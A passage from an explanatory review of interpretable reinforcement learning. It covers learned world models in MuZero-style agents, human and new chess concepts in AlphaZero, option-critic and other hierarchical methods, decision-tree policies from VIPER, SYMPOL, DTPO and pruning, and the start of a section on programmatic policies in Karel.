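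The error was close to zero for very short sequences but grew with sequence length, even when the actions came from the agent's own behaviour. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them. The model's predictions got worse as the sequences became less likely. In Cart Pole and the landing task, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. The model is therefore least reliable for questions about moves the agent would never make.

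In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested whether the model could support a search without help from the other networks. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search in the true environment. When they restored the learned prior, planning did slightly better than the policy network in Cart Pole and the landing task, but not in Breakout. They conclude that the prior both speeds up the search and steers it towards actions for which the model is accurate.

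None of these tasks is a board game, where the result may not hold. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and planning with its learned model still worked about as well as planning with AlphaZero's perfect rules. Guei and colleagues also found better latent states in board games than in Atari. Even so, anyone relying on a model's prediction about an unusual action should first test similar actions in the real environment or a simulator. If the world model is written as source code, they could also read the rule that produced the prediction.

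### Human concepts in AlphaZero, and new ones

The value at a leaf remains the biggest gap in the explanation. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, approached it by studying AlphaZero's network without the search. The network's main part has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. They trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from each layer, using about 50,000 to 100,000 positions per concept. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from Stockfish 8's scoring function. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks and pins.

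For many concepts, the probes did better on the network's internal layers than on the raw board, so the network had computed something close to these concepts even though it had learned only from its own games. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the estimates mostly followed material (the pieces each side has). King safety and mobility became important much later.

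This gives a rough idea of what goes into AlphaZero's values, but it describes a trend over many positions and can't explain why one leaf received a value of 0.33. The probes also matched the concepts only partly, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probes measure only correlation.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations, choosing the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that met a set of conditions. They took these conditions from the search tree as well as the network, so a concept could describe a plan over several moves. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI agent choose moves and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did.

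They also tested whether directions found this way affect play. When they added the direction for a known strategic theme to the network's activations, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. The earlier probes did not provide this kind of causal evidence.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

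| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the sample is small. Each player had four puzzles per concept and three or four concepts at each stage, so the percentages work out to a combined 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after. Schut and colleagues say the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Since they compared each player's scores only before and after the lesson, easier puzzles or practice could explain part of the gain.

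In one of the puzzles the players learned from, AlphaZero's planned line moves a bishop to attack Black's position, Black drives it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The apparently wasted move is useful because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king and, in one line, allows White to give up the queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the analysis, and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

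AlphaZero supplied only the moves, so people had to explain them. However, because AlphaZero's search uses the real rules, Schut and colleagues could check the explanation on a chessboard. They found that the same queen sacrifice loses for White if Black's pawn is still on its original square.

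## Do options and subgoals make an agent's behaviour easier to follow?

People had to work out which moves in AlphaZero's planned lines belonged together and why. A hierarchical agent groups its actions into subtasks. It chooses a subtask, follows that subtask's policy for a while, and then chooses again. If each subtask has a clear purpose, someone watching the agent can keep track of a few purposes instead of hundreds of actions.

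### How an agent chooses among options

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) write an option's set of starting states as I, its policy as π, and its stopping condition as β, the probability that it stops in each state. For the option "cross to the right column" in the four-cell grid, β is 0 in the left column and 1 in the right.

To choose among options, the agent needs to know what each one is worth. The value of running option o from state s is

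Q(s, o) = the expected value of r + γU(o, s′)

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) × Q(s′, o) + β(s′) × V(s′)

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The second line covers the two possibilities in s′. The option may continue, which is worth Q(s′, o), or it may stop and let the agent choose again, which is worth V(s′). If the agent always picks the best option, V(s′) is the highest Q of any option available in s′.

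From the top-left cell, "cross to the right column" earns no reward and always ends in the top-right cell. The best option from there, "go down to the goal", is worth 99, so crossing is worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01. This matches the value table because the option makes the same move.

Crossing takes only one move here, so the option doesn't shorten the description. In a grid 100 cells wide and 100 high, the trip from the top left to the bottom right would take 198 moves, and "cross, then go down" would still describe all of them.

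*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) argues that longer options are easier to interpret because they compress information, but compression alone doesn't seem to be enough. An agent that ran one option for the whole task would have the shortest possible description, and it would be useless. A name like "cross to the right column" helps a reader only if the option does the same job every time the agent uses it. In tasks larger than the grid, much depends on where the subtasks come from.

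### Options learned from reward alone

In option-critic, the method that Bacon and colleagues introduced, a person only has to choose the number of options. Training then adjusts each option's policy, its stopping probabilities and the choice among options, all to increase the return. In the version for Atari games, one neural network produces all of these, so the only part a reader can follow without further analysis is the index of the option that is running.

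Some of the learned options looked meaningful. In FourRooms, a small grid world with four rooms joined by doorways, an agent with four options tended to stop them near the doorways, although nobody had told it that doorways mattered. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, an agent with two options used one to go up and the other to go down. Bacon and colleagues found this easy to interpret, but the agents whose Atari scores they reported had eight options. "Up" and "down" also describe how the submarine moves without giving a reason for it.

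A more serious problem is that training on return tends to make options shorter and shorter. Suppose "go down" can start anywhere in the four-cell grid, as options can in option-critic, and is running in the bottom-left cell, where it pushes the agent into the wall. If it stops with probability 0.5 at each step, continuing is worth 97.04, while stopping is worth 99 because the agent could then cross to the goal. Training therefore raises the stopping probability.

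Nothing lowers the stopping probability. V is the value of the best option, so the value of continuing can at most equal it, and the difference is zero when the current option is the best one. Because the estimates fluctuate during training, another option will often look slightly better, and the stopping probability rises each time. Eventually the agent may choose a new option at almost every step, which makes the high-level account almost as long as the list of actions.

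Bacon and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding 0.01 to the difference in estimated value between continuing and stopping, which favours continuing an option that is nearly as good as the best. *When Waiting is not an Option* instead gives the agent a fixed penalty, called a deliberation cost, each time it switches options. The penalty per step is therefore a tenth as large for an option that lasts ten steps as for one that lasts a single step. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with a learned one that depends on the state and the option.

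In the opposite failure, one option takes over the whole task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a remedy called Interest Option-Critic, which learns where each option may start so that no option is available everywhere. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) attributes both failures to badly chosen training settings. These remedies can produce options of reasonable length, but none gives an option a purpose that a person could name.

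### What the extra options were doing

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that option-critic's options have purposes. Option-critic's best-known result is that agents in FourRooms do better with more options, which suggests that the agents divide the task into useful parts. Liu and Jing tested this by forcing every option to stop after each move, so that no subtask could last longer than one action. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000, when each move carried a small penalty.

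| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop after every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The improvement is almost the same in both columns, so it can't come from subtasks that last for several steps. But when the only reward was at the goal, learned stopping reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

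Liu and Jing traced the improvement to a fault in how each option learns. The original settings multiply every difference in value by 250 before it affects the policy. An action that looks better than average by only 0.032 therefore goes from a probability of 0.25 to more than 0.999 in one update. The option then almost never tries anything else in that cell, so it can't learn that the action was bad.

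In one version of FourRooms, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of the cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But different options failed in different places, so the extra ones served as backups, and the share of cells in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

Liu and Jing also found a simple repair for the fault, which was to replace 10% of the actions with random ones from halfway through training. In tests without random actions, an agent with a single option then needed 55 steps to reach the goal instead of 307. An agent with eight options and no repair needed 56.

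Liu and Jing studied performance, but their result also matters for interpretability. If the agent switches to option 5 because option 3 happens to be broken in this cell, a reader looking for option 5's purpose won't find one. The detailed evidence comes from a grid small enough to solve exactly. In neural versions with continuous movement, more exploration again made one option much better, but the effect of learned stopping was inconsistent. The criticism applies only to options that learn when to stop by maximising return.

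### Subtasks that a person can name

Other methods give each subtask a goal in advance. *SDRL* (2018) uses a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of symbolic actions leading to a goal. A person describes these actions beforehand, including how each changes the symbolic state, which represents the situation as named objects, properties and relations. The agent then learns a low-level policy for each symbolic action by deep reinforcement learning. Saulières lists two later works that also combine a planner with learned low-level policies.

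The paper's claim of "task-level interpretability" is fair. A reader can see the order of the subtasks, and the written description shows why one has to come before another. A neural network still controls the individual movements within each subtask, so the plan doesn't explain them.

Writing the description requires someone who already knows how the environment works. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, remove part of this work. A person still supplies the objects and the predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the robot has the red key", and the environment reports which predicates are true. The agent learns the rules that connect them. One of their environments is a map of sixteen rooms, some of them behind coloured locks, and one of the rules it learned there is:

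`ReachRoom(Y) ← CurAct(X,Y), Lock(X,Y,C), hasKeyColor(C)`

In words, the robot reaches room Y if it is trying to get there from room X, there is a lock of colour C between them, and it has a key of that colour.

The algorithm starts with the most general rule, that the robot reaches any room it tries to enter. When the robot tries and fails, the rule's prediction is false, so the algorithm replaces the rule with narrower versions. One adds the condition that an open corridor connects the two rooms. When the robot later gets through a locked corridor, the narrower rule doesn't cover this success, so the algorithm goes back to the general rule and looks for other conditions to add. Training adjusts a weight for each candidate rule until the selected ones fit the robot's experience.

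Each option in this system has one subgoal, such as reaching room 7, and stops only when that subgoal is met. This gives it a much more stable meaning than an option learned by option-critic. The high-level agent also receives a penalty for choosing subtasks that succeed less than 90% of the time. A reader can therefore be fairly confident about where a well-trained option will end, though not about the route. In Xu and Fekri's second environment, where a simulated robot must visit coloured circles in a set order, a standard deep reinforcement-learning method learns the movements.

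The rules predict what will happen if the robot tries to enter a room, but the agent chooses its next room with Q-learning, so the rules only partly explain the high-level policy. They are a readable world model at the level of rooms and keys. A reader who wants to know why the robot chose one open room over another has to look at the action values.

On the room map, the method needed about 40% less experience than a hierarchical deep Q-network and 30% less than SDRL. It was also about 40% faster than the hierarchical baseline at visiting the circles. Rules from the training maps sped up learning on new maps with more rooms or circles. Xu and Fekri didn't compare it with any agent that lacked both a hierarchy and symbols, because they expected such agents to do much worse.

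### Numbered skills and a tree that chooses them

For a robot arm, writing predicates can be harder than recording examples of useful movement. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from hundreds or thousands of recorded trajectories that aren't specific to the task and cuts them into ten-step pieces. One neural network turns each piece into a list of numbers, which the system replaces with the nearest entry in a table of 8 or 16 skills. A second network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the current state and the chosen skill.

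Reinforcement learning then trains a probabilistic decision tree that picks a new skill every ten steps. Wen and colleagues distil this tree into an ordinary decision tree with 64 leaves. In the Franka Kitchen environment, an episode of 280 actions involves 28 choices of skill, and a person can trace each choice through at most six tests on the positions of the arm and the objects. The second network still produces every movement.

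The main comparison is with SPiRL, which uses a neural network to choose among continuous skills. The table gives the average number of subtasks each system completed. The last column is for a decision tree that imitates SPiRL and has between 949 and 998 leaves.

| Task | SPiRL | SkillTree | SkillTree, best data only | Tree imitating SPiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set | 3.08 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 2.11 |
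| Kitchen, second set | 2.82 | 2.52 | 2.62 | 1.16 |
| CALVIN (drawer, slider and lights) | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Both SkillTree columns show scores for distilled trees. For the second, Wen and colleagues first discarded the episodes in which the agent had completed few subtasks. This helped in three of the four tasks, and SPiRL's scores involve no such filtering. Scores also varied a lot between episodes, so the small differences in the kitchen tasks don't mean much. Still, the readable tree roughly matched the neural network, while the imitating tree did far worse despite having about fifteen times as many endings. Even a tree only three tests deep completed 3.03 subtasks on average in the first kitchen task.

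The tree's leaves are only skill numbers, so Wen and colleagues had to find out what each skill does. They made the agent use a single skill throughout and counted how often it completed each subtask. Different skills tended to complete different subtasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. In a successful episode, the agent often chose the same skill several times in a row while working on one subtask.

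A label from such a test is a post hoc explanation of the skill, even though the tree that picks the skill is interpretable by design. The label is also less reliable than one of Xu and Fekri's subgoals, because a SkillTree skill stops after ten steps whether or not it has achieved anything, and its movements depend on the state. "The microwave skill" may do something else when the arm is in an unusual position. The table of skills keeps changing while the agent learns to choose among them, so people have to work out the labels after training.

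### Subtasks written by a language model

A language model can supply subtasks that already have names. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, present TheoryCoder-2. People wrote the high-level actions for its predecessor, TheoryCoder, but GPT-4o writes them for the new system. Each action has conditions and effects, as in SDRL. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with keys and doors, the language model wrote actions for picking up keys and unlocking doors. Ahmed and colleagues found that the conditions and effects of these actions were similar to those people had written.

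A planner arranges the actions into a plan, such as picking up the red key and then unlocking the red door. For each step, a search through a Python model of the game finds the moves that achieve it, and short Python functions check whether the step has succeeded. The language model writes this code and revises it when the code's predictions are wrong, but conventional search programs choose the moves. TheoryCoder-2 therefore has no neural low-level policy, unlike SDRL and SkillTree.

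People still have to supply more than a goal. TheoryCoder-2 needs a text description of the state that lists every object, a prompt with a few toy examples of high-level actions, and a description of the game. For a task in MiniHack, a dungeon game, the description even explains which sequence of actions fires a wand and how far from the monster to stand. The researchers also put the tasks in order, so that the agent learned about keys and doors separately before it needed both.

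Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder-2 with three kinds of language-model system. One chose moves directly, another wrote a new planning description for every task, and the third, WorldCoder, wrote a Python model but had no high-level actions. All of them solved the simplest tasks. Of three BabyAI levels that required both keys and doors, TheoryCoder-2 solved two. None of the others solved both of those, and no system solved the third level.

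Reusing actions also greatly reduced computation. TheoryCoder-2 used about 33,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on the level where it learned to unlock doors, but only 2,000 to 2,500 on each of the three harder levels. When it started from scratch, each of those harder levels took about 45,000.

The names in these plans can still be misleading. In an early version, the text description of the state used separate names for open and closed doors, and the language model wrote functions that wrongly relied on an open door disappearing from the description. The high-level plan would have looked sensible, but the code behind it didn't match the game. The functions became reliable when the researchers described each door as one object with properties for "closed" and "locked". Unlike with a neural skill, a reader can find a mistake like this by checking the code, but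 reading only the plan isn't enough.

### Whether people understand these agents better

Most of the evidence for these hierarchies concerns performance. Bacon and colleagues judged the Seaquest options by looking at them. Xu and Fekri measured only learning speed and generalisation, and assumed that logical rules are readable. Wen and colleagues reported completed subtasks and tree size, and their main paper includes no test with people. Ahmed and colleagues compared the learned actions with handwritten ones by eye, and say there is no systematic way to measure the quality of such abstractions.

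A direct test would show people part of an episode and ask them which subtask the agent will choose next, and what will be true when that subtask ends. Their success would probably vary by method. SkillTree's tree should help with the first question, since anyone can follow its tests to a skill number, but the number's rough label is less helpful for the second. Xu and Fekri's rules should help more with the second question, because they give the result of reaching a room but not the reason for choosing it. A TheoryCoder-2 plan lets people answer both, as long as the functions that define its terms are correct.

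## Can an agent act from a decision tree or a set of rules?

In SkillTree, a decision tree chose the skills and a neural network produced the movements. A tree can also be the whole policy, choosing every action, as it did in the four-cell grid. A good tree is hard to find because the small weight adjustments that train a network don't work directly for a tree. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes no decision, and when it does change one, the action switches completely. Researchers either train a network first and distil it into a tree, or adapt reinforcement learning to train the tree directly.

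### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to distil a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead to states that the expert never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. An older algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree play and recording what the expert would have done. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to create VIPER, which works as follows:

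1. The expert plays some episodes, and VIPER records each state and the expert's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to a sample of these records.
3. The tree plays some episodes of its own. VIPER adds the states it visits to the records, labelled with the action the expert would have taken.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to a sample of all the records so far, and goes back to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing.

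VIPER's main addition to DAGGER is a weight for each state:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of the state under the expert's policy, and the lowest Q(s, a) is the expert's value for the worst available action. If a state has two actions worth 10 and 9.9, its weight is 0.1, because choosing the worse action loses little value. If the actions in another state are worth 10 and −50, its weight is 60. DAGGER treats mistakes in the two states as equally bad, but VIPER samples its records in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 600 times as often as the first. A small tree that can't copy the expert in both states will therefore copy it in the second.

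The difference in tree size was large in Pong, where Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) for a perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are easier to verify formally than networks. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. The verification program nevertheless found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree to handle this case and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

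A decision tree that a computer can verify may still be too large for a person to work through by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about VIPER's deeper trees. Bastani and colleagues' tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes.

### The closest copy may not be the best tree

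Imitation trains a tree to agree with the expert, which isn't the same as earning a high return. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor, here with specific numbers. The agent starts in the middle. An exit in the floor nine steps to the left leads to a reward of 33, and a dead end lies just beyond the exit. A reward of 32.5 lies ten steps to the right. The expert walks left and takes the exit.

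Suppose the student is so simple that it can only repeat one action. A method that counts agreements with the expert picks "always left", which agrees in every state on its route except one but walks past the exit and earns nothing. "Always right" would earn 32.5, even though it disagrees with the expert until the last state.

VIPER's weights don't fix this example. Measuring the value lost by the student's own action would rank the two policies correctly, as Bastani and colleagues prove. But VIPER weights each state by the value lost by the worst action, which may not be the one the student takes. In this corridor, trying to go down anywhere except at the exit ends the episode with no reward, so all the states between the exit and the right-hand end have the same weight of 33, and "always left" still looks better. With only two actions the problem disappears, because the student's mistake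 is always the worst action.

The choice of expert also affects whether distillation finds an optimal tree. In an appendix to the four-cell study, Kohler and colleagues trained experts with Q-learning and then distilled them. All four actions are equally good in the goal, and when Q-learning broke ties in a fixed order, it usually learned to go left there. This doesn't hurt the expert's performance, but the expert now uses three different actions, and a tree with one test can't copy all three because it has only two leaves. Both DAGGER and VIPER found an optimal one-test tree less often than when Q-learning broke ties at random. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found one.

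### Why it is hard to learn the tree from reward

These problems would disappear if reinforcement learning could train the tree directly to maximize return. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) introduced one way to do this, by making tree-building part of the agent's task. In the four-cell grid, the agent begins each decision knowing only that x and y are between 0 and 2. It can either move or use a step to run a test, such as whether x ≤ 1, which narrows the range. After a move, the ranges return to 0 to 2. Each test earns a fixed reward, which a person sets to control the size of the tree.

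A policy that depends only on the current ranges is a decision tree, with the tests it chooses as branches and the moves as leaves. The policy must not have access to the true coordinates, because it could then choose moves without any tests.

Kohler and colleagues show that this amounts to finding a memoryless policy under partial observability. The agent must act on its current observation alone, which doesn't identify the state. An agent that knows only that x ≤ 1 could be in either left-hand cell. Moving right is worth more from the bottom one, which is next to the goal. Q-learning has only one estimate of that value for both cells, so it learns an average, which shifts whenever a change in the policy changes how often the agent is in each cell. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, even when all the rules of the environment are known, so there is probably no efficient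 method that always works.

The best memoryless policy may not be an ordinary decision tree, which has one definite action per leaf. If each test gives a reward of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, Kohler and colleagues' formulas give the one-test tree a value of about 74 from a random starting cell, because it uses every other step for a test. Always moving right needs no tests but has a value of only about 50, because it never reaches the goal from the top row. Tossing a coin to choose between right and down has a value of about 98, because it needs no tests and always reaches the goal eventually.

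To measure how much harder this makes learning, Kohler and colleagues ran the same algorithms on three problems. The agent learned an ordinary policy from the x and y coordinates in the first, a policy from both the coordinates and the ranges in the second, and a policy from only the ranges in the third. They tried many training settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Q-learning found an optimal policy in 50% of runs on each of the first two problems, but found the optimal one-test tree in only 3% of runs on the third. The 50% is low for such a tiny grid, presumably because it includes runs with poor settings, so the difference between the rates matters more than the rates themselves.

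In a separate experiment with 100 different rewards for testing, the algorithms most often produced a tree with no tests. A second value table that used the true cell during training helped somewhat, but the algorithms still failed most of the time.

Kohler and colleagues also ran a control to check that partial observability was the cause. They turned the grid into a task of labelling four points, where the next point is random whatever the agent does. In this task the ranges contain everything the agent needs, and the same kind of algorithm consistently found the best one-test tree.

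The method also did poorly at Cart Pole, where the maximum score was 200 and the trees were at most two tests deep. The best settings averaged 53 with a variant of a deep Q-network (a neural version of Q-learning) and 139 with a variant of PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Some runs found good trees, but the most common trees repeated a single action or a single test forever. A typical tree distilled from a network scored 185, and the best scored 200. This experiment is in the appendix, which may not have been through peer review.

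Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome the partial observability is probably a bad research direction. They recommend imitation, or directly training trees with a structure fixed in advance. Their result doesn't rule out the second option, because such a tree can use the full state in every decision.

### Training a tree of limited size

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) describe SYMPOL in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The method starts with a full decision tree seven tests deep, which has 127 tests and 128 leaves. PPO then learns the feature and threshold for each test and the action for each leaf. Each test gives a definite yes or no when the agent acts, but PPO treats the test's output as if it changed smoothly during updates, to calculate which way to move the threshold.

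Training a tree like this is less stable than training a network, because a change near the top can send many states down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience per update as training goes on. It uses a neural critic only during training, so the finished policy is just the tree. After the researchers removed tests that could never affect the action, the trees averaged about 50 nodes.

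Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees that they distilled from a network without using VIPER's weights. The table gives average returns (higher is better).

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, 5 tests deep | Distilled, 8 tests deep | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar landing | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
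| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

The distilled trees had about 60 and 292 nodes on average, so SYMPOL did as well or better with smaller trees on most tasks. Using VIPER instead of plain distillation made little difference, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which presents SYMPOL again, repeats this finding for small trees. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, found large savings with VIPER in Pong.

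The mountain-car tree is easy to understand. Its main rule is to push the car in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed until the car can get over the hill. This is much clearer than the three weighted sums in the program for the same kind of task. But none of the small trees performed nearly as well as the network at lunar landing. Trees did better in grid worlds, where the features are already yes-or-no facts, such as whether lava is in front of the agent. In one such task, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

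*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO, which fixes only the maximum number of leaves in the tree, although Kohler and colleagues group it with the fixed-structure methods. DTPO starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the agent plays 10,000 steps, and the algorithm calculates how each action's probability should change in the states it visited. It then fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities and keeps it if it improves the training objective. DTPO returns the best tree it found that always takes the most probable action in each leaf.

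Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average in ten and DTPO in seven. Each average covers only three training runs. These five tasks illustrate the pattern:

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | Deep Q-network (VIPER's expert) | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
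| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER did well when its expert did well, and in the tiger game both failed. A better expert might have fixed that, but in tic-tac-toe the expert was nearly perfect and VIPER's tree was still worse than DTPO's. We would expect this if the small tree that best imitates an expert isn't the best small tree for the task.

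Distillation is the natural first choice when a good network exists, but direct training makes more sense when the tree has to be very small or the available expert is poor.

### A tree that revealed the wrong goal

Marton and colleagues also show how reading a tree can help. In DistShift, a grid world, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top-right corner during training. SYMPOL solved the task consistently. The researchers read the tree and saw that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, but had not learned to look for the goal.

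They predicted that the agent would fail if the goal moved, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Neural policies failed in the same way, but this was not apparent from their weights beforehand. After training with random positions for the goal and lava, SYMPOL produced a tree that let the agent identify the goal and walk into it.

The tree let people discover the failure without first having to think of testing the network with the goal in a new place, though that test could also have revealed it.

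### Weighted rules and short formulas

A decision tree compares features with thresholds, while a logic rule can refer to objects and relations, as in "go right if the goal is to the right of the agent". This rule still works when the goal moves, unlike a tree that tests whether x ≤ 1. NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a policy made of weighted logic rules and uses a neural network to guide the search for them. Xu and Fekri also learned weighted rules, but theirs predicted what would happen, whereas NUDGE's choose actions.

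Logic rules also have limits. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, NUDGE works only for tasks with a discrete set of actions, so it couldn't set the exact force on a robot's joint. Marton and colleagues add that such rules combine true-or-false conditions, while trees can also compare measurements with thresholds. Weights also make rules harder to read than a tree. Each state leads down a single path in a tree, but several weighted rules may apply at once, and the reader has to combine them to find the action.

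A short formula suits continuous actions better than a tree. For balancing a pole on a cart, the formula might be "force = 3 × angle + turning speed" (the numbers are invented). A tree with a fixed force in each leaf can only approximate this in steps, and finer steps need more leaves. In *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Landajuela and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning to search for such formulas. The formulas it finds can be as hard to understand as the mountain-car program.

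Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine a rule-based actor with a neural critic in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. The actor is a rule ensemble, in which several if-then rules jointly determine the action. They report that this approach matched or outperformed representative methods, including symbolic ones, on seven tasks.

SYMPOL and DTPO both pair a readable actor with a critic that can be as complex as training requires. This is sensible because someone who wants to predict the agent's next action only needs to read the actor. However, the actor doesn't show how much worse the agent estimated the alternatives to be. A tree ensemble is also readable only if it is small, so Marton and colleagues excluded policies made of hundreds of trees from their comparison.

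### How far an extracted tree can shrink

One can extract a large tree and prune it instead of training a small one. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) distills networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and tries three ways of pruning them. One cuts off everything below a chosen depth. Another stops splitting once nearly all the examples in a branch have the same action.

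The third method, which did best on most tasks, runs the tree and counts how often the agent reaches each node. It removes the least-visited nodes in batches and measures the reward again after each batch. If the reward falls too far, it restores the batch and tries each half separately. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are essential, for much the same reason that VIPER gives some states a large weight.

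In Cart Pole, the last step took the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance. Results for a lunar landing task with continuous actions were less regular:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 64% |

Rewards varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations from 91 to 164 in these rows, and losing a single leaf lowered the share from 78% to 64%, so these results don't establish 32 leaves as the ideal size. The best of many pruned trees will tend to be one that was lucky in testing, so it needs to be tested again on new episodes.

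Still, 206 is far above what any small tree achieved in Marton and colleagues' lunar landing experiment. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the actions differ and Ringer and Tokic's distillation method can combine several features in one test. But they suggest that pruning a large tree is worth comparing directly with SYMPOL.

For some tasks, even the unpruned tree was too small to match its network. The half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against its network's 8,898, and the tree for a simulated walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree came much closer to its expert's score, but that expert was weaker and the tree had almost five times as many leaves.

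Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability and didn't test their trees on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils Atari agents into trees that test 16 numbers a neural network computes from the screen. A reader can follow every branch of such a tree and still not know what a test like "feature 7 ≤ 0.3" means in the game.

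## How is a policy written as a program found?

A decision tree starts again from its first test at every step, so it can't easily carry out a routine such as "repeat these four moves until you reach the top of the stairs". A program can do this with a short loop, but finding the right program is usually harder than training a network or fitting a tree.

### Why programs are hard to search

Researchers write most programmatic policies in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose grammar fixes which programs are possible. The usual test case is Karel, a language for teaching beginners, in which a program steers a robot around a grid with walls and markers. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, print the whole grammar, which takes less than a page. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn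 right, put down a marker or pick one up. It can check whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether its own cell contains a marker. The language also has "if", "if-else", "while" and "repeat", but no variables. Here is a small program in slightly simplified notation:

```
while front is clear:
    if marker present:
        put marker
    move
```

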